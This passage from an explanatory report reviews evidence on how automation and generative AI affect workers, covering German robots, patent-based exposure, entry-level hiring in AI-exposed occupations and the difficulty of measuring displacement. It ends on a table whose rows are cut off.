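The new service jobs went mostly to people who started work after 1994, not to displaced factory workers. These new workers made up about four-fifths of the increase, and people who moved in from other regions made up most of the rest. The number of local factory workers who went into services did not rise where there were more robots, and seems to have fallen slightly. The table shows how Dauth and colleagues divided up the decline in manufacturing jobs, per 100 jobs lost.

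| Group | Change in manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|
| 1994 factory workers still at the same plant | +37 |
| 1994 factory workers now at another plant | −54 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −53 |
| People from other sectors, other regions or outside work | −30 |
| Total | −100 |

Entrants therefore account for about half of the decline, and the net loss among existing factory workers accounts for only about a sixth. The entrants started in services instead of factories, so they did not lose jobs they already had. More of them also went to university, and fewer took apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think this may have left them better off in the long run, but their data don't show what the same young people would have earned in factory jobs.

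About three-quarters of the workers who stayed because of robots had moved to a different occupation at the same plant by 2014. The new occupations tended to be better paid and less routine. Some plants may have kept people because their experience was valuable, and others because dismissing them was expensive. Robots increased the number who stayed twice as much in regions with high union membership as in those with low membership, which suggests that worker protection was part of the reason. But the two estimates are imprecise, and the regions may have differed in other ways.

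### Did the Germans who stayed gain?

Dauth and colleagues followed the earnings of about 720,000 manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994. Over 20 years, workers in industries at the 75th percentile for new robots earned about €3,400 less in total (8.7 per cent of one year's pay) than workers in industries at the 25th percentile. That loss is tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the margin of error is wide, running from a loss of about half a year's pay to a gain of about a third.

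Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed at their plants gained from robots while those who had to leave lost, but their figures support this less directly than it seems. Workers in the more robotised industries earned an extra 43 per cent of a year's pay from their original plants, but they also spent 171 more days employed there, which is 47 per cent of a year. The extra days alone could explain the extra earnings, without any rise in pay. These workers earned less from other employers partly because they spent less time working for them. Workers forced out of their plants may well have lost heavily, but the researchers did not estimate their losses separately.

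The effect on pay differed more clearly between occupations. Machine operators in the more robotised industries lost about 41 per cent of a year's pay over the 20 years, and workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists may have gained slightly. The workers whose tasks the robots took over therefore lost more than the small average for all manufacturing workers.

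These results also exclude anyone who was 45 or older in 1994, the age group in which the Dutch losses were probably greatest. Dauth and colleagues measured robots by industry, so they could not tell whether a worker's own plant had installed any. Some workers who left may have worked for firms that lost business to more automated competitors.

### American workers and new patents

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, examined a much wider range of technologies by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of jobs. They used the language model GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. They then identified breakthrough patents, those that differed most from earlier patents and most resembled later ones, and measured how closely their wording matched each occupation's tasks. They called a technology *labour-saving*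 for an occupation if it matched the routine tasks, and *labour-augmenting* if it matched the non-routine ones.

The same invention can augment the labour of some workers and save the labour of others. A patent for copying DNA counted as labour-augmenting for biochemists because it matched their non-routine work, but as labour-saving for laboratory technicians because it matched their routine work. Patents for automated parking payments matched the routine tasks of car park attendants.

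Employment data suggest that the labels "labour-saving" and "labour-augmenting" are reasonable. Kogan and colleagues compared occupations highly exposed to each type of technology (at the 90th percentile) with those at the median. Over ten years, high exposure to labour-saving technology reduced an occupation's total pay within an industry by 4.6 per cent. High exposure to labour-augmenting technology raised it by 9.1 per cent, almost entirely because employers took on more people.

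The researchers linked workers' survey answers about their occupation to their Social Security earnings records from 1981 to 2016. They compared workers of similar age and earnings history who were in the same industry but different occupations, or in the same occupation but different industries. High exposure to labour-saving technology reduced a worker's earnings over the next five years by 2.2 to 2.9 per cent, or 11 to 15 per cent of one year's pay in total. The losses were similar for factory and office workers, for graduates and non-graduates, and for younger and older workers. More than half of the average loss came from a greater risk of changing employer and taking a large cut in earnings at the same time.

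Labour-augmenting technology also reduced the earnings of people already doing the work, by 1.0 to 1.7 per cent over five years, although their occupations were growing. Newcomers earned 2.4 to 4.1 per cent more than similar existing workers had earned before. Average pay can hide the existing workers' loss. Suppose 100 people in an occupation each earn $50,000, and a new technology leads employers to hire 50 more. The original workers' pay falls by 1.5 per cent to $49,250, and the newcomers earn $51,500, which is 3 per cent more than the old rate. The average is still $50,000, so someone looking only at the job mix would see an occupation that had grown by half with no fall in pay.

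Kogan and colleagues attribute this to skills that are specific to one generation of technology. A worker who has mastered the old tools loses that advantage when new ones arrive. Consistent with this, labour-augmenting technology had almost no effect on the earnings of workers aged 25 to 35 but reduced those of older workers. It also had no clear effect on the lower-paid half of workers in an occupation, while the earnings of the best-paid 5 per cent fell by 4.6 per cent. The evidence on newcomers is weaker, since they had switched from another industry, not come straight from school, and may have moved because they already had the right skills.

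Patents are also an imprecise guide to what happened at a particular workplace, because firms may use an invention before the patent is granted, years afterwards or never. The earnings measure is a logarithm, which is undefined for anyone who earned nothing in all five years, so the worst outcomes may be missing. On the other hand, the main estimates leave out any benefit that an invention brought to everyone in an industry. Kogan and colleagues found such benefits, so exposed workers' absolute losses may have been smaller than their losses relative to their colleagues.

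### Why the losses differ so much

The studies report losses over periods of different lengths, so converting them to an average share of pay lost each year makes them easier to compare.

| Workers | Comparison group | Years followed | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving Pennsylvanians who left shrinking firms | Similar workers who kept their jobs | Up to 6 | About 25% |
| Long-serving Dutch workers at automating firms | Workers at firms that automated later | 5 | 2% |
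| Americans highly exposed to labour-saving patents | Americans with median exposure | 5 | 2.2 to 2.9% |
| Germans in more robotised industries | Germans in less robotised industries | 20 | 0.4%, not clearly different from zero |
| Swedes in declining occupations | Similar Swedes in other occupations | 28 | 2 to 5% |

The Pennsylvanian figure stands out mainly because it covers only people who had lost or left their jobs. The other averages include everyone exposed to the change, most of whom were not displaced. For any such group:

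average loss = (share displaced × loss of each displaced worker) + (share not displaced × loss of each of the others)

If 8 per cent of workers each lose 25 per cent of their pay and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 2 per cent, the same as the Dutch figure. A small average loss is therefore no evidence that workers displaced by technology lose less pay than laid-off workers, since the average may be small only because fewer workers are displaced.

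How workers lose their jobs probably matters too. In a mass layoff, by the usual definition, at least 30 per cent of a firm's workers lose their jobs at once. Bessen and colleagues report that automation at the Dutch firms was more gradual and displaced far fewer people, and Dauth and colleagues report that robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany. A worker who sees the change coming can look for another job while still employed, and does not have to compete with hundreds of former colleagues. Other researchers using the same Dutch records have found lasting pay cuts after mass layoffs, so generous Dutch institutions can't be the whole reason for the smaller losses from automation.

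Davis and von Wachter's estimates suggest that a layoff costs a worker about twice as much in a slump, when few employers are hiring. The Dutch study compares workers in the same industry and year, so a recession would affect both groups, and the average doesn't show whether automation did more harm in bad years. Since firms cut routine jobs mostly during downturns, many displaced American workers probably faced the higher cost of losing a job in a slump.

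Following workers for longer can raise the measured total loss but lower the yearly average. The yearly loss for workers at the Dutch firms was still growing in the fifth year, when the data end. If it had stayed at 3 per cent for another five years, the ten-year total would have been 25 per cent of a year's pay, compared with 10 per cent over the first five years. Over longer periods, some workers recover or retire, which reduces the yearly average even if their total loss is large.

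Automation led workers to leave their employers in the Netherlands but to stay in Germany. Part of the difference may come from the technologies studied, since the Dutch data include shops, warehouses and offices, where robots are rare. The earnings results conflict less than they seem to, because the margin of error around the German estimate includes a loss of 2 per cent a year. Robots could therefore have cost German workers as much as automation cost the Dutch.

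Braxton and Taska's results suggest that the loss depends on whether another employer will pay for the skills the worker already has. The German machine operators could use their experience at another plant only if it still needed people to run machines, and the more robotised industries had fewer such jobs.

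## Generative AI since 2022

Generative AI produces text, pictures and computer code in response to instructions, so it can help with some of the work in almost any office. Most studies of its effects on jobs start from November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. They have found little change in the overall job mix, but stronger signs that employers are hiring fewer young people for some kinds of work.

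A study that found no effect in 2024 is weak evidence about the systems employers can use now. In 2023 and 2024, most people who used AI at work asked a chatbot questions or had it draft text. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could complete far longer tasks.

Researchers usually compare occupations by their *exposure*, a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or assist. The score does not measure how much people actually use the technology. Researchers from the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, found little correlation between exposure scores and records of the tasks people gave Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*.

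### A job mix that has changed slowly

The Budget Lab compared changes in the American job mix since ChatGPT's release with those in the early years of office computers and the internet. In the 33 months to August 2025, the mix changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues put the difference from the internet period at only about one percentage point on the dissimilarity index. The faster change began before ChatGPT was released, and the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady.

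Later updates have not changed this picture. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the Budget Lab still saw no marked acceleration, and unemployed people from exposed occupations were not staying out of work longer. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Firms had begun to use agents by the period this update covers, so it is more relevant to current systems than the first report.

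The researchers compare their method to an alarm that would detect a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove. In the payroll sample discussed below, workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations held about 4 per cent of the jobs. Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall in their employment, that shortfall would equal less than 1 per cent of all jobs and move the index by less than one point. If employers filled the same posts with older people, the index would not move at all. The Budget Lab's work on unemployed people has a similar gap, because someone looking for a first job has no former occupation to classify as exposed.

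A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, is more pessimistic. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), it found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

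The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. The United States had about 155 million payroll jobs in April 2023, so on these figures the white-collar share of employment fell from about 21 to 20 per cent, a real but slow shift in the job mix. The 1.5 million figure is less reliable because it depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

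They also conclude that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than dismissing them. We can learn little about this from employers' own announcements. In the first 11 months of 2025, American employers blamed AI for 55,000 job cuts, 4.5 per cent of all the cuts they announced. Gimbel told Rogelberg that some executives would rather blame technology than admit to managing badly, which critics call "AI washing".

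### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on who is losing out comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. That period runs from before ChatGPT to the first widely used agents. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and counted the workers of each age in each group.

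Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to the other three groups, this was a fall of 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4 per cent. Employment of young software developers and customer service staff fell, while employment of older workers in the same jobs grew.

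These figures mainly concern entrants. Somebody who was 25 in November 2022 was at least 28 by June 2026, so the two counts cover almost entirely different people. Most of those who were 22 to 25 at the start had moved into the next age group, 26 to 30. In that group, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 5 per cent relative to the least exposed, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a larger set of firms, the relative fall was 7 per cent, which is clearer evidence of a decline. Employment may therefore also have fallen among young workers already in these occupations, but much less than among those who came after them.

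The records of hiring and departures support this reading. Both rates have fallen since 2022, and young people's departures fell at least as much in the group most exposed to AI as in the least exposed group. If employers had been dismissing young people because of AI, departures should have risen. The gap between the groups opened in hiring instead. Telephone companies seem to have achieved much of their staff reduction the same way, by hiring fewer young women.

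Much of the 19 per cent gap reflects a change in which jobs young people hold. It doesn't mean that 19 per cent of them are out of work. About 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had exposed jobs in November 2022. Suppose that five fewer now take such jobs and five more take others. Employment falls from 57 to 52 in the exposed occupations and rises from 43 to 48 in the rest, which produces a gap of 18 per cent although just as many young people have jobs as before. In the actual data, for every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations lost about six and the others gained about four. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 per cent, while employment at all ages grew by about 6 per cent. The rest of the gap reflects slower growth in young people's employment at these firms, which could mean unemployment, further study or a job somewhere else.

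Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which separate tasks that users hand over entirely from tasks they work on with the system. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks had about 10 per cent less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, an association that weakened with age. Occupations with more collaborative use had slightly faster growth among workers in their forties. One possible reason is that AI can supply what textbooks and degrees teach, which is most of what new graduates offer, but not what people learn through practice.

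### Interest rates, technology firms and earlier trends

Around the time ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates (in March 2022), technology firms slowed their hiring from its pandemic pace, and many people kept working from home, where it is harder to train a beginner. The table shows how the estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for such influences. The estimate compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. The margins are calculated from the researchers' standard errors.

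| Allowing for | Difference in growth, percentage points | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring on this evidence. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that rates affect employment in general but see no good evidence that they account for this fall. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022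 increases affected office work.

Technology hiring explains little either. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the estimate for young workers, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. The evidence on remote work conflicts. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could and still found a link, which suggests that the difference comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

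Education matters more, because allowing for it halves the estimate. It is hard to know which figure to prefer, since exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. Allowing for education removes a separate cause if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure if AI replaces people mainly by doing what graduates learn. Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which is evidence that education is not the whole explanation.

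Trends that began before ChatGPT are a more serious problem. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The researchers reply that the pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022, so a return to normal should have ended there. But employment can fall below its old level after a boom. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly in its *Canaries dashboard*, also notes that with the fullest set of controls the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier part. Treating the decline measured from November 2022 as the effect of AI therefore overstates that effect.

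ADP's clients are not representative of the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the payroll sample and 21 in the survey. Most of the overall difference comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference.

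Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet establish how much of the gap AI caused. They are right to be cautious, but the evidence leans towards AI having played a part, because other explanations do not easily account for a gap that kept widening into 2026 and is concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, but by well under the headline 19 per cent and only in part of the economy.

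### What has happened to new graduates

If employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs, recent graduates should be having a harder time. The evidence for this depends on whether one looks at unemployment or at the jobs graduates get. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published in September, compares graduates by how exposed their degree subjects are to AI. Among the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

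In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Theirs is one of the few studies devoted to the period of capable AI agents. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

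Both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a shop counts as employed, so the setback shows up only in the earnings figures. A fall in opportunities for graduates in one set of subjects might also be too small to see in a survey of all graduates, especially since Fairlie and Wu's finding of no statistically significant rise does not rule out a small one. Most of the young women who would once have become telephone operators also found other work, but some of it was in restaurants and paid less.

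Results from other countries conflict as well. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), some researchers have found falling employment or hiring among young people in exposed occupations in Sweden as well as the United States, while others have found no distinct decline after chatbots arrived. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts have ended too, as in the American payroll data.

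California may be an exception to the pattern of less hiring without more dismissals. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track people who had a job and lost it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this team's evidence suggests higher layoff rates among graduates in work exposed to AI. A national average can hide dismissals in the places where AI has spread furthest.

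### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Exposure scores cannot show whether the employers that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini studied this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using the online CVs of about 62 million people at 285,000 American firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall was greatest in exposed occupations and came from slower hiring, not more departures. Nearly all of the data predate capable AI agents.

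Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reached a different conclusion in Denmark. They surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The second survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Danish officials can link the answers to tax records, so the researchers could follow each person's monthly earnings and hours until December 2024. Most research on AI lacks linked data of this kind, but these data end two years after ChatGPT's release and describe the effects of chatbots, not agents.

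The researchers compared changes in earnings between workers who had adopted chatbots and similar workers who had not, a method also used in the Dutch automation study. The difference was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. The difference was also close to zero for people who used chatbots every day and in each of the 11 occupations.

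Chatbot use was common enough to matter. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from the institute that published the study, reports that 43 per cent of these workers had employers who encouraged chatbots and only 6 per cent had employers who banned them. Where employers encouraged chatbots and also provided the tools and training, 93 per cent of workers had used chatbots. Of all users, 85 per cent spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. If a chatbot saved someone 5 per cent of their working time and the employer passed on a fifth of the gain in pay, pay would rise by 1 per cent, too little for the study to detect.

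By December 2024, workers who had adopted chatbots were somewhat more likely than similar non-adopters to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give people access to expertise they would otherwise lack. This is hopeful but weak evidence that the technology moves workers into better jobs. People often change jobs because they have found better pay, so a fairer comparison would be with non-adopters who also moved. There were also too few of these movers to affect average earnings.

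Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, and found no difference in hiring, departures or the employment of early-career workers. They conclude that firms' adoption of AI did not drive the decline, at least until the end of 2024.

However, comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't cannot detect an effect that reaches both. Suppose employers who use AI cut junior hiring by 10 per cent, and those who don't use it cut by the same amount because they expect to need fewer beginners soon. The comparison would show no difference, although AI caused the whole fall. A workplace that doesn't use AI could also lose business to a competitor that does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise these objections to adoption studies in general.

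Humlum and Vestergaard may disagree with Lichtinger and Hosseini partly because the two studies measure adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture who uses a chatbot, and their own surveys measure that much better. But a firm that recruits a specialist to build AI into its operations is probably reorganising more thoroughly than one that only encourages staff to use a chatbot, and it may be cutting junior posts for that reason or for several others at once. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at French firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms. This is closer to the Danish result, but total employment can stay the same even if firms change whom they hire.

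### Who could cope with losing a job

High exposure to AI would do less harm to workers who could easily find another job. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) measures workers' ability to do so in 356 occupations, which cover about 96 per cent of American workers. Their index combines the savings workers could live on while looking for work, their age, how well their skills would transfer to other occupations, and how many jobs there are where they live.

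Exposure and capacity tend to go together. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million, or 71 per cent, were in occupations with above-average capacity. Software developers and lawyers, for example, tend to have savings, transferable skills and homes in large cities. But 6.1 million people, about 4 per cent of the workforce, had high exposure and low capacity. Most worked in clerical and administrative jobs, for example as office clerks, secretaries or receptionists, and the great majority were women.

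The index seems to measure the right things, since older telephone operators and low-paid Swedish workers also fared worst when earlier technologies reduced demand for their work. Other machines took over parts of the work of bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks for decades, and both occupations now have fairly high exposure to generative AI.

But the index describes how well people could cope with losing a job, not how likely they are to lose it. It uses occupational averages, so a software developer with no savings counts as well protected. Transferable skills help only if the jobs they lead to remain, and a secretary's skills transfer most easily to other office work, which AI may also affect. The index also covers only people who already have jobs. It rates younger workers as better able to cope, whereas the hiring figures suggest that young people without a first job have lost most so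 far.

Missing out on a first job may affect entrants later because they also lose the training it would have provided. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, built a model in which young workers choose occupations partly for what they will learn. For instance, a programmer may go on to manage software projects. In the model, automating the junior occupation can lead firms to automate more of the senior one as well. The effect on relative wages softens over time as young people choose different careers, which helps those who have yet to choose more than those who have already trained.

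### Will AI resemble earlier office technology?

People who expect AI to be more disruptive than earlier office technology point to its breadth and speed. The dial telephone threatened a single occupation, whereas more than half of the young workers in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so many of the jobs they might turn to are exposed too. Firms can also adopt AI without buying machinery or waiting for a telephone exchange to be rebuilt. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

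The systems have also improved faster than any of the earlier machines. The best AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of one set of software engineering problems in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, and progress has continued since. Brookings reports that only about half of people's conversations with Claude were the kind that assists a worker, and that 77 per cent of the tasks businesses ran through their own software were fully automated. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) reports that the economist Peter Orszag accepted that AI had had little effect on the labour market so far but expected the effect to grow over the next five years.

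Economists on the other side argue that jobs are harder to automate completely than a list of their tasks suggests. Computers and the internet took decades to change the job mix, because firms had to reorganise around them. Privacy, legal liability and regulation slow adoption in law, finance and medicine. AI can outperform doctors at reading scans, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. That forecast now looks too low given how capable AI systems are in late 2026, but slow adoption could still delay their effects.

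Economics provides an example of both positions. Jason Furman, who once chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in November 2026 that about ten people with AI could handle much of the analysis that occupied a staff of roughly 35, according to EconoTimes. If ten could do all of it, the council would need three and a half times as much analysis to keep 35 people busy. Furman added that meetings, testimony and persuading policymakers are harder to automate. Another former council economist, Casey Mulligan, said that AI tools built for two federal offices had increased the demand for economists. As with the weavers, the number of jobs depends on how much of the work people still have to do and how much demand for it grows when it becomes cheaper.

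The next recession may be a better test of AI's effect on jobs than the years since 2022. Gimbel expects a downturn to give firms a stronger reason to adopt AI on a large scale, and American employers made their earlier cuts to routine jobs during downturns.

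## Whether the two effects can be measured separately

Some of the studies described so far measured changes in the job mix, and others measured what individual workers lost. Few did both, because the two measurements require different data.

| Case | What researchers counted | Did they follow the same workers? | Comparison group | What the data can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines (Bessen) | Tellers and branches | No | None | Job mix |
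| Accounting software (Autor and Thompson) | Jobs, pay and tasks in 303 occupations | No | Occupations whose tasks changed differently | Job mix |
| Office computers (Bessen) | Jobs in 317 occupations | No | Occupations that used computers less | Job mix |
| Dial telephones, later cohorts (Feigenbaum and Gross) | Young women's jobs in each census | No | Cities that had not switched | Job mix and effects on entrants |
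| Dial telephones, existing operators (Feigenbaum and Gross) | The same women ten years later | Yes | Neighbours in other work, and operators in cities that had not switched | Displacement |
| Routine jobs (Cortes) | Men's pay after leaving routine jobs | Yes | Men who stayed in routine jobs | Moves between jobs, but not exits from work |
| Shrinking occupations in Sweden (Edin and colleagues) | Earnings and time in work | Yes | Similar workers in other occupations | Displacement |
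| Automation at Dutch firms (Bessen and colleagues) | Earnings and days without work | Yes | Workers at firms that automated later | Displacement |
| Robots in Germany (Dauth and colleagues) | Local jobs and factory workers' careers | Yes | Areas and industries with fewer robots | Both |
| Generative AI in the United States (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Payroll jobs by age and occupation | Mostly not | Less exposed occupations | Job mix and effects on entrants |
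| Generative AI in Denmark (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Earnings, hours and occupations | Yes | Similar workers who did not use chatbots | Displacement among users, to the end of 2024 |

Only the telephone and German robot studies cover both existing workers and newcomers in any depth. Feigenbaum and Gross could do this in the telephone study because one machine replaced people at one task, and they knew when it arrived in each city. They point out that researchers who study how automation affects whole demographic groups have trouble separating existing workers from future ones.

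### What headcounts leave out

As the bookkeeping example showed, very different flows of workers into and out of an occupation can produce the same change in headcount. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the number of people who leave an occupation has no fixed relationship to the number who enter it.

Headcounts by age can show the minimum number of workers who left an occupation. Suppose a census finds 100 clerks aged 35 to 44, and the next census, ten years later, finds 70 clerks aged 45 to 54. At least 30 of the original clerks must have left, and more if anyone of that age joined. But the figures don't show whether those who left became managers, lost their jobs or died.

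Linked data can show where each person went and what they earned before and after. But a study that follows only people already in an occupation, as the Swedish one did, can't show what happened to those who never entered it. To measure both effects, researchers also need to follow people who reached working age after the technology arrived.

Linked data also don't show what would have happened without the technology. Researchers have to estimate that from a comparison group, and the comparison can go wrong in several ways.

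### What can go wrong with the comparison

People don't end up in occupations at random. Edin and colleagues express the problem as an equation, which in words is:

measured gap = effect on workers in declining occupations − effect on other workers + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose the word processor reduced typists' earnings by 3 per cent and left other people's unchanged, but typists would have earned 2 per cent less than the others anyway. The measured gap would be 5 per cent, although technology caused only 3 points of it. Researchers usually address this by comparing people who were alike at the start, as in the Swedish and telephone studies. But close comparisons also remove some of the decline they want to study. In the Swedish study, employment in declining occupations fell by about 39 per cent relative to other occupations before any adjustment, but by only about 20 per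 cent with the most controls.

Sorting can also happen after the technology arrives. If a city switched to dial in 1925, the women still working there as operators in 1930 had already kept their jobs through the change. Including such women would have made dial service look less harmful, so Feigenbaum and Gross left them out of the group they followed from 1930 to 1940.

Workers may also see a decline coming. If the typists with the best prospects leave before a study begins, the average loss among those who remain will be larger because they have fewer alternatives. Edin and colleagues find a similar result in a version of their model where people know about the fall in demand before they choose an occupation. In that version, fewer people become typists, those who do are less likely to switch later, and their average loss is larger for the same fall in typing pay.

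To deal with this, the researchers controlled for the US government's 1986 forecasts, which placed occupations in categories running from "declining" to growing faster than average. This comes closer to isolating declines that nobody expected, but it relies on the expectations of American forecasters rather than those of Swedish typists. It also removes part of the shift in the job mix, such as students avoiding typing because they have heard that it has no future.

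Broad occupational categories can also hide differences between the jobs within them. Sweden's later list of occupations dates from 1996, when many of the declines were already under way. Edin and colleagues point out that statisticians drawing up such a list are likely to merge shrunken occupations with healthier ones, which hides the decline. The American figures on departures have a similar weakness. The household survey behind them uses broader categories than the official list, so the bureau gives several detailed occupations the same departure rate.

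Coding errors also make some workers appear to change occupation when they haven't. Suppose 4 per cent of workers really change occupation in a year, and clerks assign the wrong code to 5 per cent of people in each survey. About 13 per cent of workers will appear to have moved, more than three times the true figure. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording each person's occupation only once, at the start, and then tracking only earnings and employment, which don't depend on later codes, but they then can't tell what new work people found.

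Other changes may coincide with the technology, as banking deregulation did with cash machines. Researchers can best address this by studying a technology that reached similar places at different times for reasons unrelated to local demand for labour, as dial service largely did. Even this method can mislead if every place eventually adopts the technology, because late adopters may be compared with early ones that are still adjusting. Feigenbaum and Gross had little reason to worry about this, since more than 90 per cent of their cities had not switched by 1940 and three other methods of estimation gave similar results. But few technologies spread as dial service did. ChatGPT, for example, was available to anyone with an internet connection within days of its release.

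The hardest problem is that the technology may also affect the comparison group, as when displaced typists compete with secretaries for work. The Swedish estimates are an upper bound on the true loss only if other workers did not lose on average, which cannot be proved by comparing workers with each other. Dropping the occupations most likely to receive displaced workers helps, but it leaves a smaller and less typical sample. Comparing whole cities captures competition within each city, but not the effect of operators who move to another city.

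To estimate effects that reach the whole economy, researchers need a model of how wages and prices respond. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022) estimate in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* that rising education and skills account for 40 per cent of the decline in agricultural employment if prices stay fixed, but only about half as much once their model allows wages and prices to adjust. One reason to expect a smaller effect is that farm wages rise when fewer people want to farm, which persuades some to stay. Estimates from a model also depend on its assumptions, which the data can test only in part.

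### How fast an occupation shrinks

Even with a perfect comparison group, the number of workers displaced would not be a fixed property of a technology. It depends on how fast the occupation shrinks compared with how fast people leave it anyway. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs over 30 years shrinks by about 1 per cent a year:

1 − 0.75^(1/30) = 0.0095

One that halves in five years shrinks by about 13 per cent a year:

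1 − 0.5^(1/5) = 0.129

The table shows what each decline would require at different rates of ordinary departure, assuming that employers dismiss people only when too few leave.

| Ordinary departures per year | Losing a quarter of jobs in 30 years: share of leavers whom employers replace | Losing half of jobs in 5 years: dismissals per 100 original jobs |
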